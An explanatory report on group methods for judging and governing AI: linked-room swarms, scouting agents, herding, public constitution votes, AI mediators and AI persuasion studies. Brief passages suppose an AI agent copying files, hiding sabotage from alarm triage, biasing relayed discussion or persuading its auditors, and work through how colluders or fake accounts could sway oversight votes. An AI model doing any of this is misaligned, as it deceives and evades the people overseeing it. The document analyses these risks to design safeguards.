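In the largest accuracy test, reported in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023), 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. They chose from ten possible answers, once in a survey and once in a four-minute conversation across 47 linked rooms. The average survey answer was off by 25% and the conversational estimate by 12%. A single question can't show that linked conversations usually beat an average, and the reported significance test compares the swarm with the typical individual, who was off by 55%. The average was also a poor benchmark if a few people guessed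 very high, as they did in Zurich, and the paper doesn't compare the swarm with the median.

The 2024 study used a harder task and repeated it for 11 weeks. Groups of 25 to 30 football fans chose five players for a fantasy team on a fixed budget, first in a private survey and then in linked rooms. The conversational teams averaged 86.8 points, and teams made up of the most popular survey picks averaged 74.2. The popular picks were a weak baseline, since even the median individual scored 77.2. People can plan how to spread a budget over five players when they talk together, but not when they vote on each position separately. This is an advantage for decisions with linked parts, but it doesn't show that the group judged individual players better. The swarm beat about two-thirds of its own members, so picking a good member in advance might have worked better.

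The company has also tried the design with groups of 48 debating the risks of AI to society. People in linked rooms wrote 51% more than people in an ordinary chat, and the gap between the most and least talkative members was 37% smaller. More even participation is useful, but it doesn't show that the groups' judgments were more accurate.

None of these tests compares linked rooms with the average of separate rooms, which would be the most informative comparison, so organisers have no evidence yet that the links are worth having. In Buenos Aires, averaging the answers of several separate small groups worked very well, partly because each group made different mistakes. Linking the rooms spreads both good arguments and errors that would otherwise have stayed in one room. To find out which matters more, an experimenter could switch off the agents in half the sessions and average the rooms' answers.

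### AI agents that look things up

An AI agent can also bring in information that nobody in the room has. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), the company and a co-author from Carnegie Mellon University tested this with baseball fans in August 2026. Groups of four or five had four and a half minutes to forecast a game. In half of the rooms, an agent called Scout followed the discussion, looked for gaps in what people knew, searched the web and posted what it found. The researchers randomly chose which rooms had the agent and swapped the two conditions after every question, so both included the same kinds of people and games.

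| Question | With the agent | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Which team will win? | 76.4% (42 of 55) | 60.0% (33 of 55) |
| Will the total runs be above or below the bookmakers' line? | 41.2% (21 of 51) | 44.9% (22 of 49) |
| Both together | 59.4% (63 of 106) | 52.9% (55 of 104) |

The agent seems to have helped with predicting winners. The difference in accuracy was borderline significant (p = 0.050), but the error was 25% smaller on a more sensitive measure that also counted the margin of victory (p = 0.006). The agent did not help with total runs, and the overall difference could easily be due to chance. Schumann and colleagues suggest that agents help only people who already have some skill at the task. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and their direct test of whether the two types of question differed fell just short of significance (p = 0.059).

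Even if the gain is real, it may have little to do with group discussion. Scout could search the whole web, where previews, statistics and betting odds are easy to find. The study did not compare the mixed groups with groups of people who searched for themselves, with a poll, or with forecasts from the AI alone. The best AI forecasters are now about level with the best humans, so an AI working alone might have matched the mixed groups. The rooms were also not linked to one another, so the study tested an AI member in a small team more than it tested a swarm.

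In surveys after the sessions, 77% of participants said their groups had made their smartest forecasts with the agent's help, but the agent had improved only one of the two types of forecast. An overseer should therefore not rely on users' impressions to judge whether such an agent helps.

### Conviction or cascade

In the marker design, members can see which way others are pulling before they have made up their own minds. Someone who needs ten seconds to think may follow the fastest members, which is how a cascade starts. But the movement could also carry useful information. If people who know the answer hold firm and people who are guessing give way, the marker will move towards the right answer.

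The company's own data show that members do follow one another. In *Analysis of Human Behaviors in Real-Time Swarms*, Willcox, Rosenberg and Domnauer had ten groups of about 24 people rate the importance of 25 school subjects from 1 to 5, first in a private survey and then as swarms. A swarm took 18.8 seconds on average. Members' first pulls, made within one second of the start, closely matched their private ratings. After that, 44% of members switched answers at least once, nearly always toward the group's initial median.

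Willcox and colleagues see this as compromise rather than surrender, because members spent about 80% of the time pulling for their first choice and often moved only one step. But compromise alone doesn't explain the result, because members' average contribution during the swarm was 0.7 points higher than their average private rating. Something about answering as a swarm made people more generous. The questions had no correct answers, so we can't tell whether the swarm's ratings were worse. But if a swarm rated the safety of an AI model on the same scale, a 0.7-point drift could raise a 3 to almost a 4 without anyone giving a reason.

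Magoulas cites a company experiment as evidence that the slider version resists herding. Participants judged whether a virtual bag held mostly red or mostly blue marbles, much as in the urn game, and the swarm had a better Brier score than the average of the private answers. The result is encouraging, but the task was simple and all the participants were trying to answer correctly.

In the accuracy studies of marker and slider swarms, people answered privately before they swarmed, so the results don't cover swarms that skip this step. Private answers also help the organiser detect herding. If the swarm's answer is far from the average private answer, the organiser can ask members what changed their minds. If they say they followed the marker's movement, that would be a reason to trust the private average instead.

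### Pushing a swarm

Researchers have paid people to manipulate prediction markets, but none of these swarm studies planted participants who wanted the group to reach a wrong answer. A calculation suggests why they should. Suppose 25 people are deciding whether to stop an AI system. Of the 20 honest members, 14 want to stop it and six want it to continue. The other five have agreed to push for "continue" whatever the evidence. In a vote, "stop" wins by 14 to 11.

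In a swarm, strength of pull matters too. The five colluders pull as hard as they can throughout, while honest members hesitate. If honest members pull 60% as hard on average, "stop" gets 14 × 0.6 = 8.4 units of pull and "continue" gets 6 × 0.6 + 5 = 8.6, so "continue" wins. In general, $k$ colluders can overturn an honest majority of $a$ against $b$ when

$$k > w\,(a-b)$$

where $w$ is the strength of an honest member's pull compared with a colluder's. A vote sets $w$ at 1, so the colluders would need nine people instead of five. Software that gives extra weight to members who never waver would lower $w$ further. Herding makes things worse, because each honest member who switches sides to follow the puck shrinks the majority by two.

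These colluders risk no money, unlike manipulators in a market, and the attack is over before anyone can investigate. Anonymity protects honest members from pressure by their bosses, but it also hides who is working together. The organiser should therefore know who the members are, even if they don't know one another. The platform records every pull, so the organiser can also check afterwards for members who pulled the same way at the same time.

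The conversational design makes it harder for a few people to sway everyone directly, because each person talks to only four or five others. Rosenberg and colleagues present this as a protection against social influence. But it gives a great deal of power to the agents that choose what travels. Suppose each room passes points to one neighbour, and an agent passes on a given point with probability $p$. In a long chain of rooms, the point reaches on average

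$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

rooms. If the agents pass on reassuring points 90% of the time and worrying points 80% of the time, a reassuring point reaches ten rooms and a worrying one only five. Nobody would notice, because each member sees only one room and every message there might be true.

The bias can be accidental. In the gumball study, the company set up the agents to pass on each room's leading choices and the main reasons for them. A rule like that could filter out a point that only one person noticed, and that person may be the most valuable member of an oversight group. The risk is greater if the agents run on a model from the developer under review. An organiser could record everything each agent read and posted, have a person compare samples of what went in and what came out, and plant a few important minority points to see how far they spread. A scouting agent needs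 the same checks, because it can bias a discussion by choosing which true facts to look up.

### When minutes matter

Speed is most useful in an emergency. Suppose a company's monitoring software reports at 3 a.m. that an AI agent may be copying files without permission. The staff on call have minutes to decide whether to shut the agent down, investigate while it runs or ignore the alarm. A Delphi panel would be too slow, and a market would have no time to attract traders.

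A private poll is just as fast as a swarm. In the X-ray study, no radiologist took more than a minute to look at an image and answer alone, and the swarm then took another 15 to 60 seconds. That extra time is worthwhile only if the swarm is more accurate than the average of the private answers, and the best evidence that it is comes from a difference of two patients in 50. A four-minute conversation is easier to justify if one person has seen the network logs and another knows what the agent was supposed to be doing, because they need to exchange facts and can't do that by moving a puck. The staff could answer privately, talk, and answer privately again, as in a very short version of the IDEA protocol.

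Software can also handle the clear cases so that the group judges only the doubtful ones. Patel and colleagues let an AI model diagnose the X-rays it was surest about and gave the 20 least certain ones to the swarms. The model alone was right 82% of the time and the swarms 84%, but the combination was right 91%. The researchers didn't check whether averaging the private answers on those 20 X-rays would have worked as well. An oversight team that sorted alarms this way would also need to check some of the cases the software classified as harmless, because an AI agent hiding sabotage would try to get it classified that way.

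Some emergencies don't require agreement. If pausing a system costs $50,000 and failing to pause during a real attack costs $5 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. A group that agrees the situation is "probably harmless" hasn't established that the risk is below that threshold. It would be safer to set a rule beforehand that stops the system if, say, two of ten people privately put the risk above 5%, or if the group fails to agree in time.

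## Public deliberation on how AI models should behave

Nobody can score a group's answer to a value question, such as whether a model should give a teenager frank medical advice, so an organiser has to defend the answer by explaining how the group reached it.

### What replaces accuracy

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that AI developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, without first settling which moral theory is true. If the procedure for choosing these principles gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, people who disagree with the result may still accept it.

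They can check whether the participants resemble the people the decision will affect. A random sample of 1,000 people measures opinion to within about three percentage points, but a large sample doesn't help if the people most affected were never invited.

They can also check whether participants' views are informed and stable. Someone who has never thought about AI and medical advice may reverse their answer within a day after hearing about a case that went wrong. Asking the same question before people learn about the subject, straight afterwards and again some weeks later shows how settled their opinions are.

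Finally, they can look for agreement across opposed groups. A principle with 65% support may have the support of nearly all of one group and almost none of the other, which makes it a poor default for a model that both groups use. But groups can easily agree on a vague statement, such as that an AI should be helpful, which almost everyone wants.

These standards can conflict. Participants who have spent a weekend studying AI no longer resemble the public, so an organiser has to decide whether to report what people think now or what they would think if they knew more.

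### A constitution written by vote

Constitutional AI is a training method in which the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. The model produces pairs of responses, a language model picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle, and the developer trains the model on those choices. Anthropic wrote the first constitution for its Claude models itself, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

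In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried getting the principles from the public instead. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the company's tools didn't cover. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
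2. On a modified version of the website Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with.
3. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators removed or rewrote statements that were repetitive, hateful, irrelevant or hard to understand, which left 275.
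4. Software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept the statements that every group tended to support.
5. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Participants could add statements to the vote and read one another's, but they could not reply to them, so this was a vote rather than a discussion. Participants did not have to defend their statements and could not talk over one another.

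To choose the statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. For a statement $s$ and opinion groups $g$, it is

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

which multiplies the share of each group that agrees. The software found two groups, one about twice the size of the other. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Overall support is about 72%, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.29. A statement that 70% of each group supports has slightly less support overall and a much better score, 0.49.

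The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, roughly what a statement gets when 85% of each group agrees.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair. A statement failed if more than about 28% of the smaller group withheld agreement, so a tenth of all participants could block it. But the score protects only groups the software detects, so a minority spread across both groups has no veto.

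The cut-off was also inexact, because each statement drew at most about 139 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. If 85% of each group truly supported a statement, its measured score could easily fall between 0.62 and 0.83. Half of all statements scored above 0.70, so chance probably decided whether many of them were included.

### What the public's principles changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of them encouraged good behaviour rather than forbidding bad behaviour.

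The public model and Anthropic's version scored almost the same on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. Raters slightly favoured Anthropic's version on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to about 53 wins in 100 comparisons. This difference is hard to interpret because the paper calls the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

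When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. On political questions, the public model refused more often. As a result, its answers matched Americans' opinions less closely, by two to three percentage points, in every group from very conservative to very liberal. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which doesn't repeat its users' politics. An overseer who judged the project by how closely the model's opinions matched the public's would therefore have marked it down for doing what the public wanted.

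The experiment doesn't show how faithfully the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied this for any model trained on a constitution. People also voted on each principle separately. One starting statement said that the AI should protect free speech even when content is offensive, and another said that it should not say racist or sexist things. A participant could agree with both without saying which should take priority, which left that choice to the model.

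### Rankings and forums

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge particular responses instead of general principles. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document describing how its models should behave.

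People agreed with the language model about 80% of the time. OpenAI presents this as broad support for the Model Spec, but if the figure counts pairs of responses, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that the language model was trained on data about human preferences, so the agreement may partly reflect that training rather than the Model Spec. The disagreements, which are more informative, clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

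Meta paid for public discussions of AI and ran them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using Deliberative Polling. In this method, a sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefing materials, discusses the subject in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. The October 2023 forum on AI chatbots had 1,545 participants in four countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. A year later, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents, according to Meta's *Community Forums*.

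| Project | What participants did | What they learned of others' views | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Proposed and voted on principles | Statements, without arguments | Trained a research model and later adopted one principle |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Ranked responses and gave reasons | Very little | Revised some of the Model Spec and rejected other proposals |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | Discussed proposals between two surveys | Arguments, face to face online | Published the results |

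Voting is cheaper and easier to analyse than discussion, and it suits questions on which people have settled views, such as whether a chatbot should be polite. Discussion is more useful when a proposal has costs that people might not think of alone. OpenAI's participants judged responses in isolation, so someone might have approved of erotica for adults without considering how a model would recognise a child. The company says future work needs to give people more context and time.

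### Who sets the questions and who uses the answers

All three companies chose the questions. OpenAI selected its prompts in advance. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, one question at Meta's 2024 forum was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", which presupposes that they should.

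Anthropic's vote was more open, since participants wrote most of the statements. Huang and colleagues think their 21 starting statements made little difference among 275. Moderation may have mattered more. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot of the time had no way to report anything. This technical decision also removed a question about values from the vote. A model that can send email is able to report illegal activity, and many people would have strong views about whether it should.

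Sponsors can also ignore the answers. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update*, OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content but rejected proposals to allow erotica and to allow political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI had reasons for caution that participants could not see in a single conversation, such as the risk of someone using its models to manipulate voters on a large scale. But it did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. It also says that changes to the highest-ranking rules are the least likely to succeed, so the public has the least influence over those rules.

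It is harder to trace what Meta's forums changed in its products. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its systems. The 2023 forum did change participants' opinions of AI. *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% before the forum to more than half afterwards. Participants may have learned about real benefits, but when a company that sells AI pays for the event, the organisers need to rule out slanted briefings, for instance by having critics of the company write half of the material.

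In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from its experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. It has since replaced the list format, which made a public vote easy to use, with a long document that explains the company's reasons as well as its rules (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models. A vote can add a principle to a list, but it can't easily supply the reasoning that a document like this needs. Discussion might, because participants give reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving principles from people's stated reasons and values as well as their choices, but notes that it remains unclear how to write a constitution fairly with input from many people.

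Anthropic's largest consultation in 2026 was a study of what Claude users want from AI. The company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) reports 81,000 participants in 159 countries. That is about 80 times as many people as took part in the vote, but they were volunteers who already used Claude, and they described their hopes and fears rather than deciding anything.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) continues OpenAI's work with its 2025 data. It contains about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. The criteria often conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For this prompt, it includes a neutral tone and cited facts but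 leaves out Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

A further test of the criteria used new responses and 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When the criteria favoured one of two responses, an individual preferred that response a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. They describe the average participant fairly well but individuals rather badly, which is a reason to let users adjust a model's behaviour instead of relying on one default for everyone.

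OpenAI's staff still make the final decisions on its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that people from across the company approve updates. Public feedback is one of several inputs. In October the company reorganised the whole document around five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Rankings of individual responses are little help in choosing such values. A sponsor that wants the public to have more than an advisory role could promise in advance either to adopt any proposal that passes a set threshold or to publish its reasons for refusing.

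### Dominance and polarisation in discussions

Discussion has problems that voting avoids. Confident or high-status people may do most of the talking. Groups may also become more extreme as they talk, which psychologists call group polarisation. If most members lean the same way, most of the arguments they hear will support that leaning, and people who want to fit in will move with the group.

In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people in Colorado in small groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals' private opinions were more liberal and the conservatives' more conservative, and members of the same group agreed with one another more than before.

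Mixed groups with moderators and balanced briefings seem to behave differently. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues, examined 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue, taken from 21 Deliberative Polls. It found no strong or regular pattern of members' views becoming more alike, groups moving towards the nearer extreme, or groups adopting the views of their more privileged members. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, invented Deliberative Polling and also contributed to the Stanford report on Meta's first AI forum, so replication by people with no stake in the method would be welcome. But the sample is large, and the Colorado groups were like-minded by design, which plausibly explains the contrast.

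Random assignment can produce groups in which everyone agrees. If 80% of participants hold one view, a random group of five has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of containing no dissenter, and a group of ten has an 11% chance. An organiser can use the first survey to put at least two dissenters in every group, so that no dissenter has to argue alone.

### An AI that drafts common ground

A skilled moderator for every small group is expensive. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in Britain on social and political questions. Participants never talked to one another directly:

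1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on the question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The software combines the predicted rankings as if in an election and shows the group the winner.
4. Members write criticisms, and the system uses them to produce a revised statement.

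The researchers trained the system on successive rounds of people's ratings, with the aim of maximising the group's approval.

The experiments involved 5,734 participants. According to Tessler and colleagues, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at about 56% of comparisons, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The result therefore shows that the AI can write a better summary than an untrained person working from the same opinions, but not that it could replace an experienced facilitator.

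Groups were less divided after using the system. Reading one another's opinions did not have this effect on its own, so the drafting and criticism seem to have mattered. The researchers also analysed the wording and found that successful statements respected the majority's position while including dissenting views. An ordinary vote among drafts wouldn't ensure this, since three members of a group of five can outvote the other two every time. Criticising a draft gives the minority another way to influence it.

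Less division is not always an improvement, because a system trained to win approval may produce statements too vague for anyone to object to. For example, a group that disagrees about whether a model should tell parents that their child has asked about self-harm might unanimously endorse "The model should take the child's safety seriously and respect privacy", which gives the developer no guidance. An organiser could check for this by asking members, after they endorse the statement, how the model should act in five specific cases. Continued disagreement about the cases would show that the statement had hidden the dispute without resolving it.

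*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, raises a different objection, arguing that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. People who never speak to each other may accept a joint statement without coming to understand or trust their opponents. A community that has to live with a decision probably needs that understanding and trust, though the sponsor of a model's rulebook may not.

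### How persuasive AI has become

A mediator that can bring people together can also bring them to a conclusion of its own. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers measured how far AI systems and skilled people could change someone's mind. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The changes below are relative to people who chatted about something unrelated:

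| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

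Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) similarly found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

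In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI argued for one side throughout the conversation. Covert persuasion might be much weaker, because people using a chatbot for other things may hardly notice an occasional political remark, let alone be persuaded by it.

### When an AI joins a discussion about AI

Even a subtly biased mediator could do harm in a public forum on AI, because participants discuss AI throughout and expect the mediator to talk about it. A chatbot used for other purposes could influence people's views on AI only when the subject comes up. It is unknown how far a mediator could shift participants' views without their noticing.

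Even a one-point shift on a 100-point scale could matter, because the same AI would mediate every group. Suppose 100 groups each have their own human mediator, who typically shifts opinion by five points, some in one direction and some in the other. Most of these errors cancel, and the overall average is off by about half a point. If one AI shifts all 100 groups by one point in the same direction, the average is off by one point, and adding participants will not reduce that error.

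The conflict of interest is also greater than in other political discussions. A developer's own model might mediate a debate on how strictly to regulate that developer, or on whether people should be able to switch such models off. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with goals of their own could persuade the people who audit them. Participants may also object to AI mediation even if it is fair. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes public disapproval both of trying to persuade people and of using AI to do it. A forum meant to make a model's rules more legitimate could therefore fail to do so if an AI runs it.

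An AI that takes part as a speaker needs tighter limits than one that drafts statements. An AI reply of the usual length contains more words than five debaters' replies combined. Capping length and speed would help, but the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Organisers could instead restrict the AI to answering factual questions, with sources, and let people do the arguing. Briefing participants first may help a little, since in the persuasion experiments the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

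AI agents can also interfere with an open online vote by posing as members of the public. Group-aware consensus protects minorities by requiring support from every opinion group, so a fake group could block statements that real people support. If 100 automated accounts all reject the same statements, the software may classify them as a separate opinion group. A statement with 90% support in each of two real groups and 2% in the fake one would then score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.016, far below the cut-off Anthropic used. Getting a bad principle adopted would be harder than blocking a good one, because people in the real groups would also have to accept it. Anthropic recruited its participants through a survey company, which makes such an attack more difficult, but a website open to anyone would have to verify identities.

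The best check on an AI mediator is to use it in only some of the groups. An organiser could randomly assign a third of the groups to a human facilitator, a third to one developer's model and a third to a competitor's, and give every participant the same private survey before the discussion, just after it and a month later. If the groups with one model become noticeably more favourable to its developer, the organiser can discard their results and still have the rest.
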